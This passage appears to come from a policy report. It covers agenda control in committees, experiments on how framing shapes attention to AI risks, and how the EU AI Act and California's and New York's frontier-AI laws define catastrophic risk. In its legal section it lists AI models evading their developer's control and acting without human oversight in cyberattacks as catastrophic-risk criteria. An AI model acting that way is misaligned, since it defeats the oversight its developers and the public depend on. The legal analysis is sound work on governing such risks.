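The lawyer and the researcher prefer bias to cyber attack, so bias wins that vote two to one. The lawyer and the engineer prefer cyber attack to loss of control, so cyber attack wins by the same margin. But the engineer and the researcher prefer loss of control to bias. Each member's ranking is consistent, yet the majority's preferences form a loop, known as a Condorcet cycle after the eighteenth-century French mathematician.

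The chair can now choose the winner by setting the order of the votes. If she starts with bias against cyber attack, bias wins and then loses to loss of control. If she starts with cyber attack against loss of control, cyber attack wins and then loses to bias. If she starts with loss of control against bias, loss of control wins and then loses to cyber attack. In every case, the option she holds back until the second vote wins.

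This assumes that members vote sincerely, for whichever of the two options in front of them they prefer. They might look ahead instead. When the chair puts bias against cyber attack and saves loss of control for the second vote, the lawyer can foresee that if bias wins, it will then lose to loss of control, which she ranks last. She therefore votes for cyber attack, which wins the first vote and then beats loss of control. The chair's plan fails only because the chair expected sincere voting. If she knows that her colleagues look ahead, she can still get loss of control onto the list by putting it against cyber attack first and saving bias for the second vote. The engineer will then vote for loss of control to keep bias from winning. Each order still produces a different winner, though not the same one as under sincere voting.

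When there are more options, voters' foresight usually restricts the chair more than it does here. Many theorists concluded that an agenda-setter has almost dictatorial power when people vote sincerely and much less when they vote strategically. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) qualifies this conclusion, because the earlier work considered only one type of agenda, while Congress and other bodies often use different ones. A setter who can choose among all the agendas that ordinary parliamentary practice allows regains some of her influence, even over strategic voters.

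### McKelvey's theorem

McKelvey (1976) showed in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* that cycles are the normal result when a decision has two or more dimensions.

Suppose a committee sets two numbers from 0 to 10, the first for how much effort a regulator should devote to present harms and the second for how much it should devote to catastrophic risks. Member A's ideal policy is 2 and 2, member B's is 8 and 2, and member C's is 5 and 8. Each member prefers whichever policy is closer to their ideal in straight-line distance. The current policy is 5 and 4, a reasonable compromise. A chair who controls all the proposals then calls three votes.

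| Policy (present harms, catastrophic risks) | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 | Starting point |
| 5, 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 7.0 | A and B vote for it |
| 10, 4 | 8.2 | 2.8 | 6.4 | B and C vote for it |
| 0, 9 | 7.3 | 10.6 | 5.1 | A and C vote for it |

The regulator now ignores present harms and devotes nearly as much effort as it can to catastrophic risks. All three members like this policy less than the one they started with, although a majority voted for every step. A different series of proposals could have led the committee to neglect catastrophic risks.

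According to McKelvey's theorem, either there is a stable policy, which no majority would vote to replace, or a chain of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. When policies lie on a single scale, the median member's ideal policy is always stable. In two dimensions, stability requires an unusual symmetry, such as members' ideal policies lying in pairs on exactly opposite sides of a central member's, and a small change in one member's views can destroy that symmetry.

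The original proof assumed that members judge policies by distance, as in the example. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) makes much weaker assumptions. Members' preferences must be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in a policy only slightly changes how much they like it, and no two members may have the same preferences, even within a small region. Under these conditions, an agenda can lead to virtually any policy, including one that everybody likes less than some alternative.

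To use the theorem, however, a chair has to know what each member wants. She must be free to propose any policy and call as many votes as she likes, and the members must vote sincerely. She also has to prevent anyone else from making a proposal, because in the example a motion to return to 5 and 4 would pass unanimously.

In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller showed why such extreme results are unlikely in practice. They located the centre of a committee's opinion using the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the members' ideals in half. They found that moving a vote towards the centre is much easier than moving it away, so plausible agendas will probably lead to policies in the central area. McKelvey proved that some sequence of votes leads to the extremes, but a real chair would need time and luck to carry it out.

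In more recent work, the setter regains some of this power. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) analyses a model in which she makes a series of proposals, adapting each one to the results so far. Although the voters look ahead and she can't commit to future proposals, she gets her favourite policy in every equilibrium, whatever the initial status quo. The result requires, roughly, that for any policy except her favourite there is another that both she and a majority prefer. This condition fails when policies lie on a single scale, because no majority will move away from the median, but it holds in many settings with more dimensions. Romer and Rosenthal's finding that a good status quo protects voters therefore depends partly on the setter having only one attempt.

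### The flying club

*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) describes an attempt to control a real decision. Plott and Levine belonged to a large flying club that was about to choose its fleet of aircraft, and they had their own preferences and an opportunity to shape the agenda. Earlier discussions had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred. Members disagreed strongly about these, and the club was to choose by majority vote at a single meeting.

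A meeting can't compare a few hundred fleets in pairs, but members can vote between sets of options, eliminating one set with each vote. In the three-member committee from the cycle example, if members vote for the set that contains their favourite, the result depends on how the chair divides the options. If she first asks whether the list should address unfair treatment or threats to security, bias forms one set and loses to the other two risks, and cyber attack then beats loss of control. If she first asks whether the danger comes from attackers or from the system itself, cyber attack forms one set and loses, and loss of control then beats bias. Both questions sound like sensible ways to start a meeting rather than manipulation.

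People don't all approach such a vote in the same way. Some may vote against the set that contains their least favourite option. If all three members did this when bias was in a set by itself, the lawyer and the researcher would both vote for bias, and it would win outright. Plott and Levine therefore assigned probabilities to the decision rules each person might use. A chair can't be sure how any one member will vote, but she may be able to predict the total in a large club.

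The club chose the fleet that the agenda was meant to produce. That result alone proves little, because the members might have chosen the same fleet under a different agenda, and nobody can rerun the meeting to find out. Plott and Levine could vary the agenda in the laboratory, where they set participants' preferences through payments that depended on the group's choice. They concluded that the club's decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental". The experiments provided the comparison groups missing from the club's case, where the prediction had succeeded with real stakes that the experiments lacked.

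Participants in these experiments had little chance to talk to each other, though. Several theories implied that the agenda would matter less if they could, since members could notice what was happening and agree on a response. Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978) tested this in *Communication and Agenda Influence* with the "chocolate pizza design", which made discussion easier. The agenda was still the predominant influence on the result. The study was not an independent replication, because two of the three experimenters had run the original studies. The 1978 article and a longer one in the *Virginia Law Review* are also not separate evidence, since both came from a single working paper by Levine and Plott (1975).

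Plott and Levine said they didn't know how widely their finding applied or exactly which principles produced the agenda's influence. The club's agenda covered only a few hundred fleets because preliminary discussions had already ruled out more than 99% of the possibilities. Neither the theory nor the experiments explain how those discussions narrowed the options.

### What the models leave out of AI policy

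These models assume that the setter knows what everyone wants. Suppose a regulator wants coverage of 9 and believes the median member prefers 4, when the member really prefers 3.5. The regulator will propose 7, the member will accept no more than 6, and the law will stay at 1. Romer and Rosenthal deliberately left out such uncertainty. It can be large in AI policy, because committee members may not have decided how much they care about a risk they first heard of last month. A cautious setter would therefore propose less than the model predicts.

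The models also begin with a fixed set of options, so they can represent a risk that voters rejected or a gatekeeper held back, but not one that nobody considered. A group can vote to address bias rather than loss of control only if somebody has proposed both, and it cannot vote on caste bias if none of its members has thought of it. As in the flying club, most of the selection may take place before there is a list to vote on.

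Formal votes are rarer still, and many of the bodies that write AI standards and codes work by consensus. If each of the five members of the first committee could block a proposal, nothing above 3 could pass, because the member at 2 would veto it. The regulator that wanted 9 would get 3 instead of 7, while a setter who wanted 2 would still get 2. A strict consensus rule thus restrains a setter who wants much broader coverage, but not one who wants slightly more than the status quo.

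Under consensus rules, a chair decides which objections are serious and when to end discussion, and the drafters decide how to turn comments into text, so in practice participants seldom all have a veto. The chairs of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for instance, revised successive drafts in response to comments and did not put amendments to a vote. This process resembles the repeated proposals in Ali and colleagues' model, but has no votes to show where a majority stands. Control over the wording may give a drafter more power than the models suggest, or less if participants can threaten to walk out or refuse to sign.

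A company's safety policy fits even less well. The executives who approve a list of tracked risks can usually also rewrite it, so a safety team that drafts the list doesn't have a setter's monopoly. The fallback still matters because the old list remains in force if the executives reject a new one. The gatekeeping model probably applies best. If the safety team expects executives to turn a modest proposal into something the team likes less than the current policy, it has a reason not to raise the subject, and no vote or veto will appear in the company's records.

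Finally, the members of these committees never change their minds. The median member still wants 4 after the meeting, however the setter describes the risks. If the member at 2 could persuade the median member and the member at 3 that some of those risks were speculative, both might want only 2. She would then have a majority for 2 even under an open rule, which gives her no procedural advantage.

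## Experiments on how framing changes attention to AI risks

Members of a real committee can change their minds, so someone with no control over the order of votes can still try to win by framing a risk differently, without having to say anything false. For example, American police wrongly arrested Robert Williams because of a facial recognition error. A civil rights advocate might cover all four parts of Entman's definition by saying that the problem is wrongful arrest, that unreliable software causes it, that the police treated an innocent man unjustly, and that the law should restrict their use of the technology. An industry lobbyist might instead present facial recognition as part of a race with China that the US is losing for lack of investment, call this a failure to protect the country, and ask for research funding.

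Agenda-setting concerns whether officials consider a subject and how much attention they give it. If a legislator starts working on AI after reading about Williams, her agenda has a new item. Framing influences what she thinks the item is about, and so whether she drafts a research budget or limits on the police.

Psychologists also use the word "framing" for descriptions that state the same fact in different words. For example, a chatbot that refuses 95% of dangerous requests complies with 5% of them, and anyone who approves of it under one description but not the other is inconsistent. The experiments on AI policy instead change the emphasis, and usually the information too, so a person who worries more about facial recognition after reading about Williams may be responding to new facts.

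### Emails to state legislators

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested what makes legislators pay attention to AI. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the US, sending each office one of six versions at random. Two versions told a story about AI, two offered expert information with a fact sheet, and two, the controls, only described the think tank. In each pair, one version emphasised technological competition and the other emphasised ethics. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives Williams's arrest and the rivalry with China as examples of the stories. All the emails invited legislators to a webinar in December 2021. Schiff and Schiff measured engagement, which meant clicking on a link or registering for or attending the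 webinar.

Emails with expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control emails, and emails with stories raised it by 34% (30% in the 2024 article). Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. Both figures are relative increases, so if 10 of every 100 offices had responded to the control emails, about 13 would have responded to the others. Legislators were as interested in ethics as in competition, regardless of party. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states that had not yet legislated on AI.

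Because the emails were randomly assigned, they must have caused the difference, but it's less clear which feature of them did. Legislators in the control group got a link to the think tank's website, while the others got a story or a fact sheet to open, so part of the increase may come from having something more interesting to click on. The comparison between the ethics and competition frames avoids this problem, since both appeared in all three types of email.

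Schiff and Schiff ran the experiment a year before ChatGPT came out and did not test a frame about catastrophic risks. Legislators could also click without giving anything up, so the experiment provides evidence on how to get AI onto a legislator's agenda but not on which issues AI would displace.

Trials in other fields also suggest that getting attention and winning support are separate matters. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomised trials, each with 5,946 to 11,212 emails to policymakers already interested in substance use. But Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that stories about early childcare can undermine state legislators' support for the policies the stories are meant to promote.

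### Headlines about extinction

Critics such as Marsh think that talk of catastrophe distracts people from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans for Study 1 in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for Study 2 in May, and 4,800 Americans for Study 3 in June.

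Each participant in the treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and another only about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in writing quality.

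Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines affected these ratings. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and that many tests will produce some striking results by chance, so the P values include a correction for this. By convention, a P value below 0.05 counts as significant.

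| Rating | Study and scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Corrected P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
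| Likelihood of immediate risks | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Most ratings of immediate risks also rose slightly, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those risks. Participants in Study 3 thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

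The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which only just missed significance after the correction. Study 3 repeated the question with more people and found a small rise. A rough calculation from its P value suggests that the true effect in Study 3 was between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2. Study 3 probably has the better measure, because its participants rated every statement about immediate risks, while those in Study 2 each rated one randomly chosen statement. However, half the participants in Study 2 were British, and Study 3 included no Britons.

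A bigger difficulty is that the questionnaire asked everyone about immediate harms. Someone preoccupied with existential risk may not think about biased hiring software all week, but will still call it a serious problem when a researcher asks. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, made a related complaint about a survey that asked his colleagues to estimate the probability of human extinction. He refused to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed an existential-risk perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If asking about a risk draws attention to it, Hoes and Gilardi's questions may have undone some of the distraction the questions were meant to measure.

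Polls suggest how much the form of a question matters. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). But when pollsters asked about 2,000 people in each of five countries to compare problems in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi also asked for rankings in their first two studies, but they based their conclusion on the ratings.

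The experiments also measured the effect of five headlines a few minutes after people read them, whereas the critics were worried about years of news coverage. The article reports only how stories about catastrophe affect concern about immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi also had a group that read about immediate harms, so the same design could test whether those stories make people care less about catastrophe.

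The title of their article makes a stronger claim than its text, which reports no "consistent evidence" of a systematic distraction. Hoes was more careful still in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on LessWrong, goes much further and cites the study as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". The study does make it unlikely that reading about extinction directly lowers people's stated concern about bias or job losses, but most of the critics meant something else by distraction.

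### Later experiments, and the lack of officials in them

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) examined more than stated opinions. Its experiment, run in late 2024, had 11,418 participants in the US, Germany and Italy. They read a fictitious politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about the economic effects of AI and automation, except for a control group, which read no statement.

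In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement also made people 12 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their view. So the framing changed what people thought the problem was and whether they thought it needed a remedy. But all three statements increased support for redistribution by a similar amount. For that policy, the fact that a politician raised the subject seems to have mattered more than how he framed it.

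Participants could then sign a real petition on Change.org. About 43% said they would, but only about 3% did. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement made people roughly 3 points less willing to sign. The gap between 43% and 3% is a reason not to treat survey answers, whether about jobs or extinction, as a measure of political pressure.

Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and to children did best. Most of the team work for organisations that campaign on AI, and they take the danger of extinction seriously. But they advise campaigners to talk about everyday harms, because they expect public anger about these to create demand for laws that would also reduce the larger risks. Their test ranked the messages by appeal and did not measure whether this happens. A parent who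 is angry about a chatbot's influence on her son may have no interest in rules about loss of control.

Engagious, a consultancy, gave similar advice based on a weaker method, focus groups held in July and August 2026. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the message that worked with both conservatives and liberals began with jobs, privacy and harm to children, went on to the breach of Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophes. The focus groups can't establish whether the order mattered, because participants weren't randomly assigned to hear the same points in different orders.

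There is much less evidence on the people who write laws or build AI, and nobody seems to have repeated Schiff and Schiff's experiment since ChatGPT appeared. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed local officials in 2022 and 2023 but didn't vary the framing, so they couldn't attribute any change in opinion to it. *How New Issues Become Polarized* is also not an experiment. It draws on a survey of 129 state legislators and on debates in three states, and identifies competing definitions of the problem as one thing that can make AI a partisan issue.

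Experiments on the general public may not show how politicians respond to framing. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compared 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents, and found systematic differences in how the two groups thought AI would affect firms, consumers and workers. The same headline may therefore worry a voter but not a councillor, or the reverse.

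*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) comes closest to a framing experiment for AI developers. AI researchers and members of the public imagined working at a technology company in ten years' time and coming to believe that its largest model had subjective experience. Some read that the company had safeguards, some that it had none, and some read nothing about safeguards. What they read greatly affected their support for the project. But safeguards change the project itself, so the respondents were reacting to a change in the facts.

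### Whether Congress followed the public

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, used Twitter to examine how American politicians' framing of AI changed from 2017 to 2019. He collected 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI to represent the public, 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 articles from the *New York Times*. He searched them for keywords that framed AI as a matter of economic innovation, ethics, or competition with countries such as China.

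Ethics rose from almost nothing to about half of Congress's tweets on AI in those three years, but only from 5 or 6% to 8% of the public's. Congress's interest in ethics grew much faster than it would have if members had simply been copying the people who tweeted about AI, so they moved ahead of the public on this subject.

Schiff also found that when the public's tweets about AI rose by one standard deviation (a typical fluctuation), Congress tweeted about AI 22% more in the same week. That is only about one and a half extra tweets, since Congress averaged fewer than seven a week. The increase was 20% for the innovation frame, 13% for ethics and 4% for competition, but the last two were not statistically significant.

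Schiff concludes that the public influences Congress when it discusses AI in general or its economic side, but not when it discusses other aspects of AI. His figures support the second claim less well than the first. Members of Congress post about two tweets a week on ethics, so the estimate for ethics is imprecise, and the gap between 13% and 20% could easily be due to chance.

Schiff warns against treating the correlations as causal. If a company announces a breakthrough on Monday, enthusiasts and politicians may both tweet about it by Friday without reading each other's tweets. He used a second model to test whether one group's tweets predict another's in the following weeks. The public's attention predicted Congress's, accounting for 9 or 10% of its variation, but not the reverse. This makes it less likely that politicians were leading the enthusiasts, but it doesn't exclude a common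 cause. People who use the hashtag #AI probably hear the news sooner than a senator does, so their tweets would come first even if the senator never saw them. They are also an unrepresentative sample of the public because they are more interested in innovation than most people.

### How to test whether one risk displaces another

The critics worried more about policymakers than about ordinary readers. A House of Lords committee, for example, said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. People can rate several risks as serious at once, but ministers have limited time to deal with them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's finding as evidence against distraction in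 individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assesses each step of the argument about institutions. Critics say that talk of existential risk has brought hype and investment to AI companies and made their executives more prominent. For the argument to hold, the talk must have caused these changes, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment. The hype or the executives must also reduce the effort that goes into addressing present harms. According to the paper, this could happen to some extent, particularly if people discuss only future systems and explicitly play down current harms.

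Evidence about meetings usually covers only one of these steps. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* reports that technology executives made up 13 of the 22 reported guests at a closed forum on AI regulation that Senator Chuck Schumer held in September 2023. Places were limited, so each one that went to an executive was unavailable to a civil rights group. But a guest list doesn't show which risks the executives discussed, or whom Schumer would have invited if no one had raised the risk of extinction.

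Findings can also depend on whether researchers measure the amount of attention or its share. Suppose a legislator's office spends six hours a month on present harms and one on catastrophic risks. After a briefing on catastrophic risks, it spends three hours on those and still six on present harms. The share of its AI work that concerns present harms has fallen from 86% to 67%, even though the hours haven't changed. If the office had instead cut its time on present harms to four hours, that would be displacement. The same distinction applies to comparisons of growth in safety and ethics papers, because a field's share can fall while it publishes more every year.

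Legal text is harder to interpret because many concerns never reach it. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 American federal documents on AI from 2016 to 2020. They often mentioned ethics in general terms but seldom followed up with specific policies. He suggests that officials found it easier to act on problems with a technical fix, such as privacy, than on inequality. This pattern predates ChatGPT and the statements on extinction that followed it, so a law passed in 2025 may omit inequality for reasons unrelated to talk of extinction.

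Extending Schiff and Schiff's experiment from clicks to legislation could settle the question. Before a session began, researchers would randomly assign each state legislature to receive briefings on catastrophic AI risks, on present harms from AI, or on a subject unrelated to AI. They would have to assign whole legislatures because members of the same legislature talk to each other and vote on the same bills. During the session, they would count the hours of hearings and meetings, the money, and the legal provisions devoted to each kind of risk. If legislatures briefed on catastrophic risks did less about present harms than those briefed on the unrelated subject, the critics would be right. Researchers would test the opposite complaint by checking whether legislatures briefed on present harms did less about catastrophic risks than those briefed on the unrelated subject.

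With only fifty states, such an experiment would detect only large effects. Research grant panels are more numerous and easier to study. Researchers could give many panels the same applications and the same real budget, and have half the panels read about catastrophic risks first. Some of the applications would have to come from outside AI. Otherwise the design would guarantee displacement, because any extra money for catastrophic risks could only come from the money for present harms. Even then, the result would apply mainly to funders, because a legislature can add hearings but a grant panel can't add to its budget.

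## How laws and public bodies define the AI risks they cover

Legislators who regulate AI risks must define them precisely enough for a company to know whether it is breaking the law. The EU describes the risks in general terms, while California and New York set thresholds for casualties and financial damage. Public bodies that test models or host summits have looser remits, which a minister can change with an announcement.

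### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the current wording of Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk.

Under the EU AI Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Suppose an employer screens job applicants with an old language model that marks women down. Many models below that level could do the same, so the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and therefore isn't systemic, however many women lose out. The Act covers recruitment software under its separate rules for high-risk systems.

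This comparison with the most advanced models also changes over time. A model that can help someone design a pathogen in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2030, but by then it may be far behind the best models. Read literally, the definition would stop covering the danger as more companies became able to create it, though a regulator would probably resist that reading.

The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". There is no minimum number of deaths, and the harm can be slow. An assistant that gradually shifts its users' opinions could qualify, especially as the EU AI Act's *Recital 110* mentions effects on democratic processes and the spread of false or discriminatory content. However, recitals explain a law's purpose but don't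 create duties, and the code of practice has a shorter list of risks that providers must always assess. Article 5, which bans manipulative AI, is less likely to cover the assistant, because the ban requires a decision that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, and a user whose opinion on taxes changes may never make such a decision.

Finally, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model through the companies that build on it to their customers. A fault in one hospital's installation doesn't meet this condition, even if it kills patients. It could still count as a "serious incident", which the Act defines separately, because a single death is enough.

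The amendments of July 2026 did not change the Act's definition of systemic risk, but they added two bans. The amended text prohibits AI that produces realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that produces child sexual abuse material. Both bans will apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Legislators could therefore act on a harm to individuals without having to argue that it threatened society as a whole.

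### Armies, laboratories and unreleased models

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. *Recital 24*, in the extract published by Mishcon de Reya, bases the military and defence exemption on the EU treaties and public international law. It bases the national security exemption on the fact that national security remains each member state's sole responsibility and has its own operational needs and national rules. In principle, then, the drafters left these risks to other laws rather than dismissing them, but whether anyone governs them depends on each country's law.

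The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a police force borrows an army's surveillance system, the system comes under the Act. But the line between national security, which is exempt, and public security, which isn't, is hard to draw in practice, so a government may be able to choose which label to use. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an article on Verfassungsblog, makes this point and argues that the exception contravenes earlier EU case law. Negotiators settled the exception's wording in the final stage of talks between the EU's institutions. Shepsle and Weingast found the equivalent stage in the US Congress to be highly influential.

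The exemptions for research are harder to interpret. One covers AI that a provider develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Another covers research, testing and development before a provider places a model on the market or puts a system into service, but it does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act applies when a developer has finished a powerful model but only its own engineers use it, for example to build a successor. Such periods of internal use are normal. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it.

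The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply when a provider places a model on the market, which means supplying it to someone in the course of a commercial activity. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* therefore concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market.

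Pistillo argues that the EU AI Act can cover models a developer uses only in-house. The Act treats models and systems differently, and a provider can put a system into service by supplying it for its own use in the EU. A recital adds that when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as being on the market. On this reading, the rules for models apply if a developer turns its model into a coding assistant for its staff. Otherwise, Pistillo argues, the Act would cover weak in-house systems but not the strongest ones.

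The same recital weakens his case by exempting a model that a company uses for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It then strengthens his case by stating that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. However, a recital cannot override an article, and his argument depends on use *in the Union*, so a company whose engineers all work in San Francisco could reply that it has put nothing into service in Europe.

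Pistillo also thinks the exemption for science is narrow. He compares it with the EU's chemicals regulation, which treats small-scale experiments under controlled conditions more leniently than research to develop a product. By this analogy, someone who trains a model to study how such models work would be exempt, but a developer that uses a model to improve its next commercial model would not.

Coverage is much less certain for models that a company keeps to itself, which are often its most capable, than for models it puts on the market. The code of practice has providers assess a marketed model's risks throughout its life, including before release.

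### More than 50 people in a single incident

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers internal use explicitly. Its definition of risk is much narrower than the EU's. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy from an archive of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to one of two results. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property worth more than $1 billion is damaged or lost. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done at least one of the following:

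- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act now has the same definition. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table applies the definition to some invented cases.

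| Foreseeable harm | Catastrophic risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One unsupervised cyberattack kills 51 people | Yes | More than 50 people in one incident |
| Ten separate unsupervised cyberattacks kill 40 people each | No | No incident exceeds 50, although 400 people die |
| The same ten attacks each also seriously injure 11 people | Yes | Deaths and serious injuries count together, making 51 |
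| Doctors follow a model's wrong advice on a drug, and 400 patients die in one incident | No | The model did none of the listed things |
| An unsupervised cyberattack cuts a company's share value by $2 billion and does no other damage | No | Both laws exclude the lost value of shares |
| An assistant gradually shifts millions of people's opinions | No | Nobody dies or suffers serious injury, and no property is lost |

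The ten attacks fall outside the definition only if the developer can be confident that none will kill more than 50 people. Suppose each attack kills 40 people on average, with deaths varying as independent chance events do. Each then has about a 5% chance of killing more than 50, and the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 40%. A developer that foresaw this would have to treat the risk as catastrophic. The single-incident condition more reliably excludes harms that kill one person at a time. If conversations with a chatbot led 400 users to suicide over two years, no single incident would come close to the threshold.

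Developers must still report some smaller incidents. If a developer loses control of a frontier model and even one person dies or is hurt, the developer must tell the state within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York. If the developer in the example had also lost control of its model, it would have to send the state ten reports about deaths that its published safety framework was not required to cover.

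An earlier draft of SB 53 would have treated the ten attacks differently. Its threshold was higher, at more than 100 people, but it applied to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. If the ten attacks belonged to one campaign, their 400 deaths would have counted together. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that by September the threshold was 50 people and the text referred only to a single incident. The lower threshold made the definition broader for single incidents, but the removal of "scheme, or course of conduct" made it narrower for repeated harms. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill, but this doesn't establish who wanted those words removed.

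### Which developers the state laws cover

Both states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a frontier safety framework. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

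New York originally used a test based on spending. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a large developer was one that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. A start-up that spends $300 million on training and sells nothing would have been a large developer under that test, but it isn't one now because it has no revenue. It must still report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a framework or assessments of internal use. A company that keeps its models entirely to itself may therefore be exempt from the duty written for internal use, because it has no sales.

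The text published by the New York State Senate also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. California bars its cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### The drafters' reasons

SB 53 opens with legislative findings that justify its focus on the largest developers. Legislators wanted to learn about serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. They acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future, and that the state might then need more legislation. Because they openly deferred the decision on smaller companies, critics can check whether those companies' models now pose such risks.

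The law also provides for a yearly review of its definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The reviewing officials must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law applies to it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria support a threshold based on computing power or revenue, which a company can check before it acts, better than one based on casualties, because nobody can know beforehand whether an attack would kill 45 people or 55.

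The findings contain no reason for the number 50 or for the single-incident condition. California's yearly review considers which companies the law should cover but not the definition of catastrophic risk, so the state has no procedure for noticing that the law covers the wrong harms. New York's procedure is broader because its yearly report, starting in 2028, may recommend changes to any part of the law.

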